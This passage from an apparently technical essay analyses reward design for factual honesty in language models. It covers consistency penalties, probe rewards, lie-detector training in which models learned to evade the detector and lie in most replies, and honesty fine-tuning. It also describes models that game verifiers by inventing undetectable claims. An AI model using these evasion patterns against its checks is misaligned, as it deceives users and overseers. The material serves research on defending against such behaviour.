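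The penalty on *inconsistency* is easier to apply, as it needs only the model's answers to related questions. Suppose the developer asks in separate conversations who designed the tower and when Marlow was born, and subtracts $c$ if the answers can't both be true given the tower's completion in 1871. The verifier accepts Marlow as the architect 90% of the time and the honest denial 20% of the time. It accepts her true birth year 95% of the time and an invented one 5% of the time. The expected totals are:

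| Answers | A page gives her birth year | No page gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Not Marlow, born 1869 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Marlow, born 1869 | 1.85 − $c$ | 1.87 − $c$ |
| Marlow, born 1839 | 0.95 | 1.87 |

If a page gives her birth year, any $c$ above 0.70 makes honest reporting the best policy. If no page does, a contradiction-only verifier accepts either year 97% of the time, and inventing an earlier birth is the best policy at any higher penalty. Christiano and colleagues give the general form of this counterexample, in which a bad reporter can learn to keep its story consistent. The penalty is still useful because it can turn documented facts into evidence about conclusions that no document states.

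Several contest entries proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator's answers depend only on the footage and the actions. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could use the state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities consistent with the footage, so its answers would vary with the state without reporting it.

This trick would be easy under a contradiction-only rule. A model asked for the date of a battle that no page mentions could pick a year based on some irrelevant activation, and the verifier would accept any year it chose. Supporters of one version argued that such variation lowers reward because it moves answers away from the ones the evaluator scores highest. That is a good reply where the documents single out one answer, but it doesn't apply to questions they don't cover.

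Another group of entries would start with a simple model whose honest reporter is easy to find, then make the model more capable in small steps, letting the reporter change only slightly at each one. The KL penalty reflects a similar hope that a model that starts honest will stay honest. The Alignment Research Center worries that a more capable model may begin to represent part of the world in a new way. To stay honest, the reporter would then have to learn to translate the new representation, and learning to copy the evaluator may be a smaller change. A language model could therefore stay honest about what it remembers but give the popular answer about anything it has inferred.

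These counterexamples show only that a penalty can fail. A bigger problem for someone working with a particular model is that most of the penalties depend on quantities that are hard to measure in a real network, such as the complexity of a policy. The consistency penalty is the exception, so it is the easiest for a development team to try.

### Rewarding agreement with a measured belief

A more direct approach is to measure what the model believes and reward it for saying so. Suppose an answer earns an extra $\lambda$ if it matches the measured belief, and the measurement is right with probability $a$ on questions where belief and documents disagree. If the verifier accepts the popular answer 90% of the time and the honest one 20% of the time, honesty earns more when

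$$\lambda(2a-1) > 0.7.$$

$\lambda$ has to exceed 0.875 when $a=0.9$ and 3.5 when $a=0.6$. If the measurement is wrong more often than right, a larger $\lambda$ makes the problem worse. The relevant accuracy is the accuracy on disputed questions, which can be far lower than the overall accuracy.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT with rewards from probes. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each is false. The model must then keep, retract or correct each suspect claim, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections. The reward probes read the activations of the frozen starting model as it processes the text, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It can still find wording that the probes misjudge.

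The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer mistakes unprompted. The corrections themselves contributed 13 points. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which seems to have improved what followed. For each correction, the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as the grader that supplied their training labels.

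That grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, so the probes learned to imitate a retrieval-based verifier, and their training labels include errors that the web repeats. A simple probe might still detect what the model believes, if that fits most of the labels and is easy to read from the activations, but it might equally detect what the web generally says. Prasad and colleagues show that probes can provide factuality rewards with little compute, but anyone who wants to use them for honesty should first test them on claims that the documents get wrong.

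### Training with a lie detector

If the measurement is imperfect, training may teach the model to fool it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when this happens. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations in which the prompt supplies several facts and a user asks about one of them. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has a truthful reply and one that contradicts the prompt.

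Researchers trained a simple classifier to detect lies from a language model's activations, using correct labels for 5% of the data, and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, to imitate hurried reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless the classifier flags it. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting preferences, mostly with the same group-relative method that factuality training uses.

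If the detector catches a lie with probability $t$, the lie earns $2(1-t)-t = 2-3t$ on average, so it should earn less than the truth once $t$ exceeds a third. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in over 85% of their replies. The calculation fails because it treats all lies as equally likely to be caught. A model that tries many replies can find the kinds of lie the detector misses, and training reinforces those. The same thing happened in Moya and colleagues' digit experiment, where accepted errors crowded out the rest.

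Cundy and Gleave identify three factors that determine whether a model becomes honest or learns to evade the detector: the detector's accuracy, exploration during training, and the KL penalty. With a detector that caught about 95% of lies, the trained model lied in fewer than one reply in ten. Direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of replies and doesn't let the model try out its own, kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one ($\beta$ below 0.05), about nine replies in ten were undetected lies.

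The last result is awkward for factuality training, where Chen and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001 to 0.003 and Xie and colleagues used 0.001. The rewards and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer who added a lie detector to either procedure shouldn't count on the existing penalty to keep the model honest. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, Cundy and Gleave's model opened each reply with a note of caution and a vague reference to "initial reports".

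Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration during training, strongly penalising drift from an honest starting model, and keeping a separate detector out of training. Lies are easier to detect in DolusChat, their dataset, because the truth is in the prompt and the detector's training data resemble its test data. A detector may be less reliable at reading a belief stored in the model's memory, such as one about an obscure building.

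### Honesty training on other subjects

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training for honesty on material unrelated to the lies they wanted to prevent. That restriction suits factuality training, where developers can't label answers on subjects that nobody can check.

The training data used about 10,000 generated prompts that instruct a model to deceive, and paired questions about those instructions with honest replies. In one example, a car adviser is told to play down dangerous faults. A customer later asks whether its advice about grinding brakes was honest, and the model learns to reply that it wasn't. Combining this fine-tuning with a prompt that asked for honesty raised the average honesty rate further, from 52% to 65%. Fine-tuning on code or ordinary web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the gain from the honesty fine-tuning didn't come merely from further training of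 models that had learned to lie.

The combination reached or came close to 80% honesty in three of the five settings, but did much worse on the model with a hidden objective. For that model, fine-tuning achieved 36% honesty and prompts alone 10%. Methods that alter activations did worse on average than prompting and fine-tuning.

Detection improved less. The best method did only modestly better than asking a model whether a quoted statement was false. Steering the model's activations towards honesty before asking gave an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that an honest version of a model could grade the original during training, but they didn't test whether its grades would stay accurate under the pressure that Cundy and Gleave describe.

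Honesty fine-tuning may also transfer poorly to a model that predicts a verifier. The fine-tuning trains a model to admit deceptions it was told to carry out. A model that names Marlow because pages name her was given no such instruction, and may not recognise its answer as a deception. If verifier training has changed the model's beliefs, honesty fine-tuning will only make it report the new beliefs faithfully.

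### A worked choice

Suppose a company trains an assistant under a contradiction-only rule, using a verifier that searches pages the company saved a year ago. The verifier works well on documented subjects, where $s$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.05, but 25% of users' questions concern recent events and 15% concern obscure subjects.

The team should begin with the recent questions, which take little work to fix. It saves the pages again, runs the verifier on the old and new copies, and removes any training question on which the verdicts differ, unless someone confirms the new answer. This removes many of the verifier's mistakes that the model could predict. It can't help with events after the model's pretraining data ends, because the model has no knowledge of them to report. The best it can do is say that it doesn't know.

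The reward for "I don't know" therefore matters, and at present it is 1, which no answer can beat. If the team wants the model to answer when it is at least 60% sure, the earlier threshold formula gives a reward for abstaining of

$$a = f + 0.6\,(s-f) = 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.59.$$

An answer held with 90% confidence then earns 0.86 and beats abstaining, while one held with 50% confidence earns 0.50 and doesn't.

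With this change alone, inventing something obscure would earn far more reward than admitting ignorance, because a claim that no page mentions still passes 97% of the time. The team should give undocumented claims a reward of 0.59 as well. The judging model then has to distinguish "supported" from "not mentioned", which a simple pass doesn't do. The team can check the judging model's verdicts by running it again without any passages. If it still marks a claim as supported, the verdict didn't come from the documents.

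On obscure subjects, honest answers, inventions and abstentions now all earn the same reward. A large reward for honest answers at the start helped in the Datalog experiments, but it wouldn't break this tie because no certificate distinguishes an honest answer from an invention. The team might consider a lie detector and test it on 100 statements that the starting model knows to be false. If the detector caught 75, its detection rate would be too low for use as a reward in group-relative training, according to Cundy and Gleave's results. Even if it caught 90, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

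The detector is better kept out of training and used to test the model. The team can add honesty fine-tuning after the verifier stage, so that the verifier's rewards don't undo it. The team can also use its budget for specialists to audit a sample of accepted claims about obscure subjects, and ask the model for confessions that name the facts behind any doubt.

The team should then compare belief, answer and verdict on questions where the retrieved pages are wrong, both before training and after each stage. Suppose the model reports its belief on 55% of these questions before training, 42% after the verifier stage and 60% after honesty fine-tuning. The fine-tuning more than reverses the drop, but two in five answers still don't match what the model believes, so the company shouldn't present the assistant as reliable on obscure subjects. If the last figure had stayed near 42%, it would be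 better to find the training questions that caused the drop than to pay for more honesty data.
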